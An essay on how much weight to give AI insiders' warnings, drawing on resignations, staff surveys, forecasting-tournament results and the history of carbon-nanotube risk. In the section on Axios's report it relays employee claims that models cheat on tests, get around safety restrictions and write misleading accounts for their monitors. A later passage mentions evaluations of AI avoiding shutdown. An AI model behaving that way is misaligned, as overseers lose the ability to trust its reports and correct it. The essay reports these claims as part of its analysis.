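When David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he drew on a different kind of knowledge, that of how the organisation handles risk. He had been at the company for three and a half years and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing systems and then fixing the problems that appeared. Bot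 Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable.

Robinson proposed that AI companies copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single mistake can lead to disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." If he is right, some of the relevant expertise belongs to people who have never trained a model. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it cancelled the launch of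 a model that had failed its safety tests, which is some evidence for its claims.

Sceptics online wanted to know what Robinson had earned. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports a proposal that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. One commenter said such people had made enough money from AI to speak freely about it. The proposal is reasonable, because someone who has already cashed out risks less money by giving a warning, which makes the warning weaker evidence of sincerity. But a person who has sold everything is also closer to being disinterested. The critics seem to want a witness who has made little money from AI and doesn't resent having made so little.

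On 8 October Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many safety-minded staff followed his advice, the companies would lose some of the people best able to notice danger, and surveys of the remaining staff would show less worry even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Axios's report on staff fears

The broadest account of opinion inside the companies is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

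These fears concerned things employees said they had seen, unlike Coxon's fear of what competition would lead to. One was that models trained by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests, get better at cheating on the tests, including by getting around safety restrictions. Another was that the most advanced models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and sometimes write a misleading account for the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't observe unreleased models, so here employees do have important knowledge that nobody else has.

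OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. It said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In their replies, neither company disputed that staff were worried.

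Several employees told Mills that executives did not understand how severe the risks were, and staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This seems to conflict with Marks's claim that senior people worry most. Both could be right if Marks meant senior researchers, or if the companies differ. An executive may also be as worried as the staff but decide to continue because they believe a competitor would be worse. An employee who wants to stop may think that executive doesn't understand the danger.

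Two dozen sources would make a very small survey, even though that is a lot for a news story. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so even if all the sources had worked there, they would have made up about half a percent of the staff. They were also willing to talk to a reporter about their fears. Their statement that many colleagues agreed with them is better evidence than their own opinions, since a person can describe the mood of an office without sharing it, but worried people tend to have worried friends and so may overestimate how many colleagues agree.

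### How common such people are

Most of the AI cases have a similar chronology. Where someone's worry is on record, it usually appeared before the change in their stake.

| Person | First sign of serious worry about extinction | Change of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Early 2023, at Google | Left in May 2023 |
| Bengio | Early 2023, at a university | Founded a safety organisation in 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | Before joining OpenAI in 2022 | Gained shares, then risked them in 2024 |
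| Hubinger | 2019 or earlier | Joined Anthropic later and is still there |
| Coxon | Made public on resigning | Gave up unvested shares in September 2026 |
| LeCun | None | Left Meta in 2025 and founded a company |

The record suggests that those who left were already worried and left because of it. If self-interest had blinded people to the danger, as the simplest form of the reply about self-interest holds, some should have become worried only after leaving, once their income no longer depended on the company. But people who leave because they are worried are the ones who resign in public. Someone who left for a better salary and slowly became worried over the next two years would have no public resignation letter, and so would be less likely to appear in the record.

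Ignorance and greed cannot explain all the warnings, because some of the people who know most about building AI think it may kill everyone, and several have accepted losses to say so. Some people who dismiss the danger also have nothing to gain from reassuring the public. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research on the ethics of AI, lost her job there in 2020 in a dispute over a paper criticising language models. Although she has since been one of the AI companies' fiercest critics, she regards talk of extinction as a distraction from the harm AI already does.

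Case histories can't show how many people are worried and how many are not. Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 people. If 5 percent of them are seriously worried and one in 50 of the worried resigns in public, there will be 10 public resignations. If half of them are seriously worried, but only one in 500 of the worried resigns in public because the rest need their salaries, there will also be 10.

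Attention then magnifies the cases that do occur. Coxon's announcement had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo, or 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. That does not mean there was 28 times as much worry, and engineers who think things are going well and decide to stay get no such attention. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in 2024, the month after Leike and others left, that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after.

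Employees' support for an AI company's leader is no easier to interpret than a resignation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back. They may have trusted him, or thought that the board had behaved badly. They also had a chance coming up to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale probably wouldn't have gone ahead without him. Signing the letter didn't require any view on how dangerous AI was, and the signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and left the following spring to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence.

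## Forecasts and fears checked against what happened

Anyone can check a forecast that gives a date, whatever the forecaster's motives. If practitioners are calm because they know more, they should predict the near future of their technology better than outsiders do. If their interests have distorted their judgement, their mistakes should tend to favour those interests.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

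From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. Slightly more than half were superforecasters, so called because they had accurately predicted events such as foreign elections up to about two years ahead. The rest were experts on one of the threats or on extinction risk in general.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they looked at other teams' predictions and revised their answers.

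The institute rewarded accuracy on questions whose answers would soon be known. For questions about dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would predict, and scored better the closer they came. This gives people a reason to understand the other side, but it can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

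The table below gives the AI forecasts that Rose Hadshar and the institute wrote up. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
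| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in each row specialize in that threat, except in the last two rows, which cover experts of all kinds. The two groups agreed about asteroids, where they had a long record to reason from. Karger took this as a sign that the experts were not simply careless with small numbers.

The tournament is a poor test of people who work on AI, because few of its AI experts seem to have done such work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. The experts' 3 percent is better read as the opinion of people who know about risk.

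Selection affected both groups. Readers' comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite the institute's full report, which found that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives extinction risk a high priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. He suspected that the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

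Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed few minds. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. A more charitable explanation for the extreme forecasts is that someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses people would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. That doesn't explain why the most worried overestimated other people's worry, but they may have done so because they talked mostly to people who agreed with them.

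### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI achievements that followed.

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
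| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts' advantage is probably modest, closer to 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the averages. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns for all four results would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent, and all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

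The experts' higher forecasts for AI progress may not come from knowledge of AI. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, so their forecasts look better when it happens to move quickly.

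Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. They did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

So the public did know less about the near future, as Brooks would expect. For his explanation of worry to hold, people who know less must also worry more. Among the tournament's participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, from AI or anything else. In the public sample, however, more accurate people tended to give lower estimates of risk. This fits Brooks's view, but good forecasters may also be better at handling very small probabilities, whatever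 they know about machines.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

More recent forecasts also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who has long argued that human-level AI could arrive soon, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

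| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
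| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

The forecast for 2054 is the most relevant to Brooks's claim, because it came from more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They knew how AI systems are built, but OpenAI published its solution about 28 years before their median date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar error. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

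Company leaders' predictions came closest to what happened, even though they have a stake in promising rapid progress. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. This is only partly to their credit, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will look good when progress is rapid, and 18 months is too short to include a slow period. Todd also had formal, numerical forecasts from experts and superforecasters, but only public remarks from most executives, which leave more room for judgement about whether they were right.

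Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who are among the most worried forecasters, expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75 percent. They were grading their own predictions, but they had published specific numbers that others can check.

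Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 20 points above the median forecast. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Brooks's view that a machine's performance on a task is a poor guide to how soon it will change the world has therefore held up better than his view that outsiders expect too much of machines.

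Superforecasters have since changed their expectations more than experts have. In 2022 they expected advanced AI, as defined in the tournament, in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2046. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. Its respondents were different people, and they were forecasting a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree this AI had arrived before 2100, and the 2047 and 2050 forecasts assume that it arrives before then.

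Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some questions. Their median date for AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Yet they were also the most hopeful group, with about 70 percent expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public.

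### Why forecasting capability well doesn't settle the danger

Benchmarks test forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but not forecasts of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it does.

A follow-up to the tournament suggests that agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive would settle little of the disagreement about its dangers. The institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, and then to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times when both groups assumed the same progress. So a superforecaster who admitted to having badly underestimated AI would still have little reason, by their own estimates, to become as worried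 as the experts.

Waiting won't settle the chance of catastrophe either. Suppose that humanity is alive in 2100. People who gave AI extinction a 3 percent chance had expected survival with 97 percent probability, and people who said 0.38 percent had expected it with 99.62 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible should then favour the lower one with a probability of

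0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7 percent

More than 70 years of evidence would have moved them by less than one point. About 112 separate civilisations like ours would have to reach 2100 safely before the odds favoured the superforecasters by 20 to 1. Karger pointed out that lower estimates are even harder to test, because an event will almost certainly not happen whether its probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

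### Questions about harm that researchers could score

Predictions of smaller harms by a set date are a better test. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual State of AI Report, includes two that its publishers will grade in 2027. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, the numbers that make up a system its owner keeps private. The other is that a US regulator or stock exchange will blame an abnormal share price movement on many AI agents placing similar orders for ordinary investors.

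Questions like these become useful when worried and unworried people both put probabilities on a long list of them. If the worried gave each of 100 such harms a 30 percent chance of happening within a year and five happened, their record would be poor, and we could take their larger fears somewhat less seriously. If 40 happened and practitioners had given each a 5 percent chance, we should instead give less weight to the practitioners' views. Either adjustment should be modest, since a forecaster who is right about stolen model weights may still be wrong about extinction.

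The most informative questions are about steps towards the feared catastrophe. In the institute's structured debate on AI risk, the sceptics gave about a 1 percent chance that independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. Few people on either side of the dispute have said in advance what evidence would change their estimate.

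Many warnings are conditional, such as a claim that releasing a model without safeguards would lead to a serious attack. If the company adds the safeguards, nobody learns whether the warning was right. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

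### Self-replicating machines and carbon nanotubes

There has been more time to check forecasts about nanotechnology. In 2000 Bill Joy thought the breakthrough leading to Drexler's assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. Nobody has built one, and no self-replicating machine has escaped from a laboratory. Joy was wrong about the timing, and the chemists who told the public not to expect such machines soon were right.

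The result is weaker evidence about whether assemblers are possible, because hardly anyone has had the money to try building one. Caution doesn't explain much of their absence either. Joy wanted scientists to give up the research, but governments never banned it. It received little funding mainly because most chemists thought it would fail.

The fear that some nanomaterials would behave like asbestos proved much more accurate. Asbestos is dangerous largely because of its shape. Immune cells in the lining of the lungs can't enclose a long, stiff fibre to clear it away, and the resulting inflammation can lead decades later to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining. Toxicologists reasoned that long, stiff carbon nanotubes should cause the same harm.

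In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues tested this by injecting 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, where the lining is similar to that around the lungs. Some mice received long nanotubes, others short or tangled ones, and others long or short asbestos fibres. Within a week the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and small scar-like lumps, much as the long asbestos had. The short and tangled nanotubes did little. The experiment was too brief to show cancer, and because the tubes were injected, it did not test whether inhaled tubes would reach the lining. But it confirmed a specific prediction about which tubes would do harm.

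In 2014, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, reviewed the evidence on carbon nanotubes. It classified one long, rigid type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans because it had caused tumours in animals. It judged the evidence on all other types insufficient to classify them. In 2016, Japanese researchers reported that rats that had breathed MWCNT-7 for two years developed lung cancer more often than unexposed rats.

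European Union law now treats multi-walled carbon nanotubes at least 30 nanometres wide and 5 micrometres long as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled, so employers must replace them where they can and otherwise limit exposure. In the United States, the federal workplace safety institute has recommended since 2013 that workers breathe no more than one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of air. This limit is not legally binding, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviews new types of nanotube before companies may sell them and can impose conditions.

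### Whose worries fared better

Toxicologists have the best record on nanotubes. They said that some nanomaterials would be dangerous and others not, and they identified fibre length as the feature that mattered. Their specific prediction about long fibres deserves far more credit than their general warning that nanomaterials might be harmful and needed more study, because the warning was hard to get wrong and also suited people who needed grants.

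Developers judged the danger to workers least accurately. In the North American survey of 2010, two years after the mouse experiment, they still rated that danger lower than toxicologists and regulators did. Their low concern about consumer products looks more justified so far, since no widespread illness has followed from the use of tennis racquets or computers containing nanomaterials.

Some of the public's fears have held up better than others. In the American survey of 2007, ordinary people worried more than scientists about lost jobs and an arms race, and there has been little sign of nanotechnology causing either. They worried less than scientists about health, where the clearest hazard appeared. Australians in 2013 were much more worried than academics about nanomaterials in sunscreen and food. Studies have since found that very little of the titanium dioxide or zinc oxide in sunscreen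 reaches living skin. Whether the worry about food was justified is unsettled. The European Union banned titanium dioxide as a food additive in 2022 because its advisers could not rule out that the powder, which is partly made of nanoparticles, damages DNA. Regulators in Britain and Australia looked at much the same evidence and disagreed.

No one has yet linked a human cancer to carbon nanotubes. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure to asbestos, and companies began making nanotubes in large amounts only in the 2000s, so it is too early to conclude that workers have escaped harm. In 2009 Chinese doctors blamed nanoparticles for lung damage in seven women who had worked with a spray coating. Two of the women died. But the room was badly ventilated and the women had also breathed other chemicals, so the cause remains disputed.

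If workers do stay healthy, precautions may be the reason, and a simple accuracy score would then underrate the people who called for them. Suppose a toxicologist gave a 20 percent chance of an outbreak of lung disease among nanotube workers, and a developer gave 2 percent. Factories respond to the toxicologist's warning by enclosing their machines, and no outbreak occurs. The squared errors are 0.04 for the toxicologist and 0.0004 for the developer, so the developer appears far more accurate, even if 20 percent was the correct probability for factories that took no precautions.

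Worried people could abuse this argument by crediting their warnings for every disaster that doesn't happen. Researchers can check such a claim by finding out whether anyone took the precautions. In the worldwide survey of laboratories and manufacturers, those that saw no special risks in their nanomaterials were less likely to monitor their workplaces. If their staff turn out to be as healthy over the coming decades as the staff of careful firms, after adjusting for which materials each group breathed and how much, the developers' calm will have been justified.
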